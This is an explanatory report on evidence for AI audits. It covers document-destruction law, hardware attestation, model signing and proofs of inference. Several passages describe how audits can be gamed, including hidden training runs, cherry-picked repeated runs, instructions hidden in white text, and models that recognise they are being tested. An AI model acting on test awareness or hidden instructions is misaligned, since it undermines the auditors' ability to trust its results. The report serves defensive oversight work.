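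Andersen learned on 19 October that the SEC had asked Enron for documents. On 23 October David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron team, called an "urgent" and "mandatory" meeting and told everyone to follow the policy. The appeal court's opinion, *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (Higginbotham, 2004), cites a chart of waste paper shipped from the Houston office. Shipments had stayed below 500 pounds for most of the year, but on 25 October they reached nearly 2,500. Staff also deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files, at least three times the usual number.

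The SEC served its subpoena on Andersen on 8 November, and the next day Duncan's assistant told the team to stop shredding. House investigators said in early 2002 that they had found no employee who had objected, although according to the government's brief someone had warned both Duncan and Temple of the danger.

### The conviction and its reversal

Duncan pleaded guilty. He told the jury, "I obstructed justice," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Auditor Details Shredding of Enron Papers*. Andersen's lawyers argued that the team had only been tidying its files before supervisors visited from Chicago, and that many documents had survived. The jury convicted the firm on 15 June 2002, and the court fined it $500,000 and put it on probation for five years. The conviction also ended Andersen's work as an auditor of listed companies, which did the firm far more damage than the fine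 and probation.

*Document Destruction After Arthur Andersen* reports that the jurors based their verdict mainly on an altered memorandum that Temple had circulated, and apparently less on the shredding. She had suggested removing the statement that Andersen considered a draft Enron press release misleading.

Prosecutors relied on section 1512(b) of the federal criminal code, which punishes anyone who "knowingly" and "corruptly persuades" another person to destroy documents needed in an official proceeding. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed" its conduct was lawful, as long as the firm intended to "subvert, undermine, or impede" the SEC's fact-finding.

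On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously held that these instructions were wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) reports that the Court required awareness of wrongdoing and a link between the act and a particular proceeding. The Court also found "impede" too weak a test, since anyone who lawfully withholds a document impedes an investigation to some extent. Cooley's *Never Too Late?* quotes the judgment's statement that a manager ordinarily does nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid retention policy, even one designed partly to keep information from the government.

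The New York Times noted that the Court did not decide whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent. Prosecutors could have tried the firm again but dropped the case, and Duncan withdrew his plea.

### How a retention policy can serve as cover

Temple and Duncan told people to follow the policy and did not have to tell them to destroy evidence. The instruction refers to no particular document and has an innocent meaning, so an employee can obey it in good faith and a manager can later defend it as good housekeeping.

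Higginbotham's distinction is still useful, although the Supreme Court reversed his decision. He saw nothing improper in following a retention policy when no investigation was likely, but thought that suddenly enforcing a "lazy" policy when investigators were about to arrive was easier to view as improper. An auditor can test for sudden enforcement without recovering any deleted files, by comparing how much was deleted before and after the bad news. The weights of Andersen's waste paper were useful evidence because someone had recorded them all year, including the quiet months.

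Suppose an AI developer deletes its agents' transcripts after 30 days. The deletions are probably routine if the setting is three years old, but the developer needs to explain them if an administrator switched it on the week after an agent leaked a customer's data. The written policy may be the same in both cases, so the auditor needs the history of the setting. Even an old setting can destroy evidence if nobody suspends it after an incident.

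### What Congress changed in 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a few weeks after the verdict. Section 802 added two crimes to the criminal code, in sections 1519 and 1520. Section 1519, which Language Log's *SCOTUS* (2015) reprints, applies to anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record, or makes a false entry in one. The person must intend to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or "the proper administration of any matter" within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

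Under section 1519, prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant persuaded someone else to destroy or alter records. An investigation doesn't have to exist yet either, because the law also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter. If an engineer changes a failed safety result in March because she expects a federal agency to ask for it in June, she may commit the crime in March. Clement and colleagues predicted that most prosecutors would use this section to prosecute document destruction from then on.

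The section's main limit for AI audits is that it requires a link to a federal matter. It may not cover an engineer who changes the same result only to impress a private auditor, though it might if she expected the auditor's report to reach an agency. Other laws, such as fraud laws, could still apply.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also added section 1512(c), which sets a prison term of up to 20 years for corruptly destroying or altering a record to keep it out of an official proceeding. The new section closed a gap in section 1512(b), which punished people who persuaded others to shred documents but not people who shredded them alone.

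Section 1520 requires auditors of listed companies to keep their workpapers for five years, and a knowing and wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison. The SEC's Rule 2-06 extends the period to seven years and also covers emails and memos with conclusions, opinions or analyses about the audit, including those that contradict the auditor's final view. Andersen's policy had been to destroy much of this material.

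The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard AS 1215 adds a deadline for completing the audit file. The deadline was originally 45 days after the auditor released the report, and the board has since shortened it to 14. After the deadline, the auditor may not remove anything and must label each addition with the date, the reason and the name of the person who made it. These rules bind only financial auditors, but an AI auditor and its client could adopt them by contract.

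### A fisherman and a rioter

Two later Supreme Court cases narrowed these laws. One involved John Yates, a Florida fisherman who had 72 undersized red grouper thrown overboard after an inspector had measured them. Prosecutors charged him under section 1519, which covers any "record, document, or tangible object". The Court threw out his conviction 5–4 in 2015. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS limits the “tangible objects” covered by 18 U.S.C. 1519* (2015) explains that the main opinion limited "tangible object" to things used to record or preserve information. Justice Elena Kagan objected that a fish is plainly a tangible object, and that lower courts had applied the section to a corpse and a cement mixer.

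The Yates decision has little effect on digital evidence. An agent's log is a record, and the disk that holds it preserves information. A file of model weights probably qualifies too. A delivery robot that had injured someone might not, unless prosecutors could treat it as a store of data.

Joseph Fischer took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Prosecutors charged him under the second half of section 1512(c), which covers anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government must show that a defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of records, documents or other things used in the proceeding. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, gave creating false evidence as an example. A developer who invented a test log for a congressional hearing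 could therefore still face this charge, even if no genuine log had ever existed.

### Lost data in civil lawsuits

In a civil lawsuit, destroying or altering evidence that one has a duty to preserve is called spoliation. Under American case law, the duty begins when a party reasonably expects litigation, which may be months before anyone sues. That party should then place a legal hold on anything relevant. By this test, Andersen's duty had begun by 9 October 2001, a month before the subpoena.

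Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data. In its current form, which the e-Discovery Team reproduces, it applies only if a party should have preserved the data, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace them. The court's response then depends on intent:

- If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures to repair the harm, but nothing stronger than necessary.
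- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the data, the court may presume that the data were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

Before December 2015, several appeal courts had held that negligence could be enough for the presumption, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The rule's drafters rejected this because carelessness doesn't suggest that the lost material was damaging. Their reasoning is sound, but under the rule the other side has the heavy burden of proving intent after the best evidence may have disappeared. The change does not apply to paper, as IAALS (2016) points out, so a court may treat the shredding of a printout more severely than the deletion of the file it came from.

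A default setting can become evidence of intent, as happened with Google's internal chat system. The system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to them even after litigation had begun. In 2023 a federal judge let the jury in Epic Games' antitrust case against Google infer that the missing chats would have hurt the company.

An auditor can withhold a favourable conclusion without proving that records were destroyed intentionally. If a developer has lost the only log that could support its claim, the auditor can report that the claim is unverified, whatever caused the loss.

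### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted to use ChatGPT's output logs to show how often it reproduced their articles, and worried that relevant conversations were being deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to erase.

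The order covered people with free and paid personal accounts, and many companies that used OpenAI's models in their own software. It exempted Enterprise customers and customers whose contracts ruled out data retention. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people uninvolved in the lawsuit. The publishers replied that users who had obtained articles without paying might be especially likely to delete their chats. In June a district judge upheld the order.

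OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and to continue preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. The court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order too in January 2026.

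In a dispute like this one, a judge who doesn't yet know which conversations matter has reason to order the company to keep them all, because deleted ones can't be sampled later. An auditor who starts before a dispute arises can agree with the developer to keep a random sample from the start, with names removed. This approach seems better for an AI audit because it preserves far less private data.

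### Penalties for false information in AI laws

Some AI laws now punish false statements directly.

| Law | False information covered | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to national authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | The same, from providers of general-purpose models to the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Since August 2026 |
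| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's compliance with its own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | False or materially misleading statements about similar matters | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |

Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that certify some high-risk products before sale. They are the AI Act's closest equivalent to outside auditors, so Article 99 may come closer than any of the other laws to punishing a developer specifically for misleading an auditor. But for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, providers assess their own systems without a notified body.

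SB 53's ban on false statements isn't limited to those made to the government, so a false claim to a private auditor could violate it. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law's penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Because the ban covers only statements, it doesn't apply to deleting a log. SB 53 requires developers that publish a redacted safety document to keep the unredacted version for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep the underlying logs.

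### Whether penalties deter

There is little direct evidence on whether the laws deter people from destroying documents, because nobody can count the documents that people decided to keep. Destroying documents could already lead to 20 years in prison when Volkswagen and Audi staff deleted theirs in 2015. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on corporate crime in general and found no consistent deterrent effect from punishment alone, but better results from regular inspections and from combining several measures.

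Andersen's collapse also helped researchers estimate how often corporate fraud is detected. Its former clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, compared the frauds found at these companies with those found at other companies. They estimated that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. The estimate depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies.

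If that rate applied to false safety statements, the expected cost of a $1 million penalty would be about $333,000, which is small compared with the value of launching a model on time. Doubling the chance of detection would deter a developer that weighs only expected costs and benefits as much as doubling the fine would. Losing customers can cost far more than the fine, as it did for Andersen, but that loss also depends on someone discovering the falsehood.

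## Hardware attestation of AI evaluations

Hardware attestation is meant to make false test scores harder to produce. The test runs in a sealed part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the software that ran there. The signing key is in a chip, and neither the developer nor the auditor is supposed to be able to read it, whereas Sapa's laboratory would have held its own key.

### How remote attestation works

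A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the computer can't read. The processor encrypts that memory, so even an administrator who controls the operating system sees only scrambled data.

An auditor elsewhere needs evidence that a particular program is running in a genuine TEE. Remote attestation provides it in four steps:

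1. As the TEE starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. If there are several components, each hash feeds into the next, as in a hash chain. The final value is called the measurement.
2. The auditor sends the TEE a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and any data the program adds, such as the hash of a file. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
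4. The auditor checks the report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) divides the last step, verifying the attestation report, into three checks. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement must match an approved one, and the nonce must be fresh. If a developer edits the test program before loading it, the measurement changes. A report resent from last month fails the nonce check, and an invented report fails the signature check because the developer has no key to sign it with.

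The second check depends on where the approved measurement came from. If the developer supplied it, a match shows only that the developer is running the program it chose. To know what that program does, the auditor has to read the source code, build the program from it and get the same hash, which requires exact build instructions. The measurement also describes the software only at launch, so it stays the same if someone later exploits a flaw in the program.

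### The Attestable Audits protocol

Developers don't want to hand over a model's weights, and auditors don't want to hand over their test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. If either side runs the test alone, the other has to trust the result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose in *Attestable Audits* that both sides send their material to a trusted execution environment (TEE).

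The auditor first agrees with a regulator on the test code and dataset. A fresh TEE then starts, generates a key pair and attests to its measurement and public key together. This shows that the private key was created inside that TEE by the approved program. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation and encrypt their files with keys that only this TEE can recover. The TEE decrypts the files, hashes them and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in either side's files from interfering with the measurements.

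The trusted execution environment (TEE) outputs a signed statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset, and publishes it in a transparency log. If Meta had produced its leaderboard answers for Llama 4 in such a TEE, anyone could have hashed the downloadable weights, compared that hash with the one in the log, and seen that the score came from a different model.

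Schnabl and colleagues add one protocol before the audit and one after it. In the first, a TEE can quantise the model, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory, and attest that the smaller version came from the full one. In the second, the developer can serve the model to customers from another TEE, which shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. A user who received a dangerous answer could use this statement to show a regulator that the answer came from a model that had passed the audit.

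### What the prototype measured and cost

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. These enclaves have no access to GPUs, the chips that normally run language models, so Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ordinary CPUs and quantised it to 4 bits per weight. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test), a summarisation task, and ToxicChat (used to count toxic answers).

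| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
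| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Generating 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) took about 15 hours in the enclave and just over eight minutes on the GPU.

Running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on the GPU. Moving from the GPU to a CPU multiplied the cost by 21.7, and adding the enclave multiplied it by another 2.2. The paper's introduction gives these two figures side by side, so readers could easily mistake 21.7 for the total. With the same four cores, the enclave was about 10% slower than the unprotected machine. Most of its extra cost came from renting a machine twice as large, which Schnabl and colleagues needed because Amazon's enclaves share a machine with an ordinary host system.

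The toxicity results for the enclave and the GPU differ by only one answer in 500, but the MMLU scores differ by 7.5 percentage points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the MMLU gap to the lower precision and to a difference in how much text the model could take in. They also suggest that a developer could audit the quantised model and deploy the full one, using the attested link between them to argue that the audit is a valid approximation. That link proves that the quantised model was derived from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A less capable quantised model could also look safer on a test of dangerous skills than the full model that customers will use.

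### Confidential computing on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version using GPUs with built-in TEEs might reduce the overhead to about five times. Later figures cited in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) are far lower, at less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the audited one, and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides more detailed measurements. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, once with confidential mode on and once with it off. Well-configured systems lost 1–3% of their speed when answering prompts in confidential mode. Some widely used serving software, which its developers had not adapted to confidential mode, lost 30–40%.

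Confidential mode hardly slows the calculations themselves. The slowdown arises because the hardware encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPUs, and each command to a GPU takes longer. In one synthetic test, the CPU sent 181 commands for each step of text generation. Confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long when the commands went one by one, but only 4% longer when the software bundled them. Bundling doesn't help with the traffic between GPUs, which is why a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

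A multiple-choice exam is likely to cost relatively more to protect than a long written task, because with eight GPUs the same model lost 14.4% when its answers were 256 tokens long and 1.1% when they were 2,048. If these percentages also applied to the GPU in the Cambridge experiment, 100,000 tokens would cost roughly 12 to 14 cents, compared with $5.80 in the enclave.

That estimate is a projection, because Asad and Grunseid did not repeat the audit. They also left out the time needed for attestation and start-up, and did not test whether the protection works. Both work for Confidential.ai, and the similar result they cite is from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, so an independent replication would be useful.

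Support for several GPUs at once is so new that recent sources disagree about whether it exists. Schnabl and colleagues listed its absence as a limit of the technology in 2025, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still did so in April 2026. But NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode for its older Hopper chips in which several GPUs work within one confidential virtual machine, although data passes between them unencrypted. Blackwell chips encrypt that traffic too, so an auditor can now test a model that needs a full eight-GPU server.

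A model spread over several servers is harder to protect, and the largest training runs use many thousands of GPUs. Confidential mode blocks the direct network transfers that GPUs in different machines normally use, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown from working around this. On a single server, they found that training ran 10–13% slower in two configurations and 24% slower in a third that used 8-bit arithmetic.

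The CPU and the GPU have separate trusted execution environments, each with its own attestation. An auditor who checks only the CPU's attestation has no direct evidence about the GPU, which runs the model. Intel and NVIDIA offer a joint service that verifies both attestations.

### What an attested score leaves open

A processor will sign a test's result whether or not the test is any good. The hash identifies the 500 questions exactly, but someone still has to judge whether they were the right questions. A model that can recognise when it is being tested can also do so inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

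Schnabl and colleagues' protocol releases only one overall result, which protects the questions but can hide scoring problems. The quantised model scored 51.4% on MMLU, but would have scored 57.4% if the answers that the test code could not interpret had been excluded. The code therefore marked about one answer in ten wrong because of its format. In a safety test, code that treated unreadable answers as refusals would make the model look safer than it is. The auditor can reduce this risk by having the code also report how many answers it could not interpret.

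A developer might also repeat a test and publish only the best score. The same quantised model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on MMLU in the three CPU set-ups, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute these small differences to randomness in how the model generates text. Their protocol offers some protection if the questions are secret. Each new TEE has a new key, so the developer can't start another run until the auditor has encrypted the questions for that TEE. If the benchmark is public, the developer can run it as often as it likes beforehand.

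The machine's operator could also cut its power or network connection before an unwelcome result reaches the log. Schnabl and colleagues exclude this interference from their analysis. But the TEE publishes an attestation when it starts, so the auditor can ask the developer to explain any run that started and produced no result.

The TEE for serving customers would show whether they get the attested weights, but only if the developer uses one and somebody checks its attestations. The developer could still change the filters, the tools or the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation). According to Bicakci, Microsoft's confidential service for running models has a public attestation policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. An auditor who wants to rely on attestation after the test could make a similar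 policy a condition of the audit.

### Attested records of individual decisions

The same method can record a single decision. Bicakci proposes it for agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. Applicants want proof that the procedure was fair, but they could game the scoring rules if they saw them. For each application, the agency would keep a signed record containing a hash of the submitted file, a hash of the text the model received, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the output.

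The two input hashes differ because the agency first cleans the file to remove any instructions to the model that applicants might have hidden in it, for example in white text on a white page. The cleaning takes place outside the TEE, so the attestation does not show that the agency did it honestly. An applicant who kept the original file can check the first hash, which would expose a substituted document. To check the second hash, an auditor would have to repeat the cleaning and compare the results. If the agency had deleted a paragraph that supported the application, only the second check would show it.

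### Physical attacks and the chip makers' replies

Whoever controls the signing keys can sign an attestation for software that never ran. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon supplied the trusted execution environment (TEE), owned the computers and signed the attestations. Amazon also develops AI models, so if one of them were audited with this setup, Amazon would be attesting to the test of its own model.

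Outsiders also have trouble checking the chip makers' work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights and the test questions.

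In October 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that they had used physical access to defeat the TEEs in current Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek reported that they also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on those processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company did not design its technology to resist physical attacks and plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also maintains the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope.

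This position is reasonable for a bank that rents computers in a guarded data centre and worries mainly about malicious software, but not for an audit in which the developer owns the building. Schnabl and colleagues intend their protocol to withstand attackers with physical access and rely on memory encryption to stop them, so its guarantees are weaker than they assumed. An auditor can compensate by running the test in a data centre that the developer's staff can't enter, but then has to trust the data centre's operator.

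Researchers have also found flaws that need no physical access. Ansari lists a series of them in SGX, an older Intel TEE. Because an attestation covers the firmware (the chip's built-in software), an auditor can reject a machine whose firmware version has a known flaw. An auditor who accepted results from that version before anyone knew about the flaw should repeat those tests.

### Proposals for chips that record training

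A developer can keep a training run out of an audit by never mentioning it, and attesting to the runs it does declare won't reveal the omission. Several proposals would have the chips, or the companies that supply power and computing, keep records of all large-scale use. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms as of April 2026, including these:

| Mechanism | What an auditor could learn | Readiness |
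|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage data | How many chips a customer used, of which type and for how long | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | That a large cluster was running, but not what it computed | Usable now for rough detection |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Needs research and development |
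| Proof of training | Whether the declared process produced the model | Needs research and development |
| Joint cryptographic approval | That every required party approved a training run | Speculative |

On-chip metering would help most with undeclared runs, because it would supply the totals that Brundage and colleagues' compute accounting needs. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that could do this, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and software can access them. A more secure proposal, which has no working prototype, would add a second processor in a sealed enclosure. This processor would monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip and erase its secret keys if anyone opened the enclosure.

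For proof of training, the chip would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and send their hashes to a server the inspector trusts. The inspector could then rerun the training from one saved copy and check whether it produces the next. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both secure and efficient.

Location checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server's challenge within one millisecond, it must be within 150 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to go there and back. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method was designed to enforce export controls, but it could also help an auditor confirm that an attested machine is in the same region as the agreed data centre.

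*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds the idea of encrypting the connections between chips so that an outsider can verify which ones worked together. This would help an auditor check the claimed size of a training run. According to the report, which is based on an August 2024 workshop, the main obstacles are that the chips would have to resist tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including states, without exposing trade secrets, and that the mechanisms would have to suit many different chip and network designs.

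Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work started in 2026, metering would be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2034. Brundage and colleagues hoped that audits at their highest assurance level could be ready by late 2027, so the first such audits would probably have to proceed without on-chip metering. In the meantime, auditors can compare a developer's declared training runs with its cloud provider's bills. If a developer trains in its own data centres, the electricity supplier's meter readings may be the best outside record of how much computing it did.

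## Signed software, signed models and proofs of computation

A chip can sign a statement of which program ran inside it. Software companies have ordinary servers sign similar statements about how they built a program, and AI developers can do the same for a model. Signing on an ordinary server takes very little computation, but a developer that controls the server can make it sign a false statement. Cryptographic proofs and repeated training runs depend less on the developer's honesty, but they take far more computation.

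### Build records with in-toto and SLSA

A software attestation is a signed statement that links inputs, a process and outputs. The open standard in-toto provides a general format for these statements. A second standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), specifies what a build record should contain and how well a company should protect its build system. SLSA defines this record, called provenance, as the builder's attestation that it produced specific files by following a specific build definition.

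Suppose a company's build server turns the source code of an agent harness into a program that customers can install. In SLSA's format, the server's statement has these main fields:

- **subject:** the name and hash of the finished program
- **externalParameters:** the options chosen for this build
- **resolvedDependencies:** the source code and libraries that went into it, with their hashes
- **builder id:** the system that ran the build

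A customer can compare the program's hash with the subject, check that the source code came from the expected place, and reject builds from an unknown server. Anyone with the source code can also try to rebuild the program and compare the result.

The information in a signed build record usually comes from several systems. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide for the build tool Bazel, explains that the file store supplies the hashes, while the system that schedules builds supplies the identity of the builder and the source. If either system supplies incorrect information, the server still signs it.

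A customer also needs to know whose key made the signature. With Sigstore, a free signing service, an engineer logs in through an identity provider such as Google. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to the engineer's account for a few minutes. The signing software uses the key once, discards it, and records the signature in a public append-only log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the customer verifies a model by specifying the expected account and identity provider. As with Certificate Transparency, a company can search the log for signatures its staff didn't make, which could reveal a stolen account.

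### From dataset hash to signed weights

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that it removed all instructions for making pathogens from a dataset and trained a model only on what was left. It hands over three signed records:

1. A data engineer's statement gives the hash of the filtered dataset, d, and describes what the filter removed.
2. The training service's statement lists d and the hash of the training code as inputs, and the hash of the finished weights, w, as the output.
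3. The release team's signature covers w.

The auditor finds that all three signatures are valid, that d and w match from one record to the next, and that the deployed file also has the hash w. The model may still have learned from the removed text. The false statement can enter at step 2, because the developer controls the training service. An engineer could feed in a second dataset and leave it off the list, or start from weights already trained on the unfiltered data.

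The description in step 1 could also be false, but the auditor can test it by getting the dataset, checking its hash and searching it for pathogen instructions. The auditor has no similar test for an input missing from step 2. Omitting an input would be harder if a cloud provider ran the job and signed the record, since the developer would have to deceive the provider or persuade it to collude.

### The OpenSSF model-signing project

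The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has adapted these tools to AI models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced a program that can sign models of any size and format in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). The project's leaders work at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Developers can sign with Sigstore, a certificate or their own key pair, and all three methods use the same hashing scheme and signature format.

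The project mainly addresses tampering between the developer and the user. Google (2025) points out that nobody can inspect a model's weights the way they would inspect code, so an attacker who changed them could do a lot of damage unnoticed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says that a valid signature confirms that the user has the file its creators intended.

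Support for model signing grew during 2025. OpenSSF credits contributors from Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among others. In July, the SciPy talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) extended the method to datasets, and in September the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). OpenSSF also presented Google's work with Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, as an example for other platforms. By May 2026 the signing software had reached version 1.1.1. However, contributing code does not commit a company to signing its own models, so an auditor still has to ask whether the developer signs its releases and which employees can sign them.

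### How a proof of inference works

Signed weights are little use to customers who reach a model over the internet, because they receive only text. A zero-knowledge proof of inference can show them that a particular model produced the text, without revealing its weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights, then attaches a proof to each answer. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) thought this would help auditors confirm that the model in use is the one they evaluated. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed producing such proofs for a model's answers to a whole test set, so that readers could verify a published score.

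The proof has to be quicker to check than the original calculation. Most of that calculation consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that C = AB, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Recomputing C in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and check whether

Cr = A(Br)

The check takes only 3n² multiplications. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and even one entry of C is wrong, the check passes with probability at most 1/p.

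In a real proof, the verifier doesn't hold the matrices. The provider commits to the weights and the intermediate results before it learns the random numbers, which the software derives from a hash of the commitments. The protocol reduces all the equations to claims about a few values, and the provider must show that these values agree with its commitments. Random masking can keep the values from revealing the weights.

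### FlashProve and Sable

Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion parameters, appears to be the largest model with published proofs of computation. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), researchers from the company and several partners presented FlashProve, which produced those proofs. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), published the same month, describes a system that handles longer texts but smaller models. FlashProve's speeds and sizes in the table come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

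| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
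| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers randomly sampled answers | No | Yes |

The two overheads have different baselines. FlashProve's overhead is its GPU time relative to that of a fast commercial-style set-up processing the same text, while Solberg compared Sable with his own software for running the model.

Proving has become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds. The start-up Attestable claims 53–77 tokens a second on another model but has not published its code.

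Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving 500 test answers would cost $32 if each question and answer together were 4,096 tokens long. That is affordable for an audit, though perhaps not for every customer request. Sable suits models with public weights, because its proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 requests.

### The integer copy of the model

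Both systems prove the output of a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits, so the order of operations can affect the answer. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. GPUs may add numbers in a different order depending on the software and how many requests they process together, so the same prompt does not always give exactly the same result.

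The integer copy avoids this but behaves slightly differently from the original. According to Solberg, FlashProve's copy chose a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If differences occurred independently at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token answers would match throughout. As this estimate would suggest, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A provider that wants exact proofs has to serve customers the integer copy, and the auditor should test that copy too.

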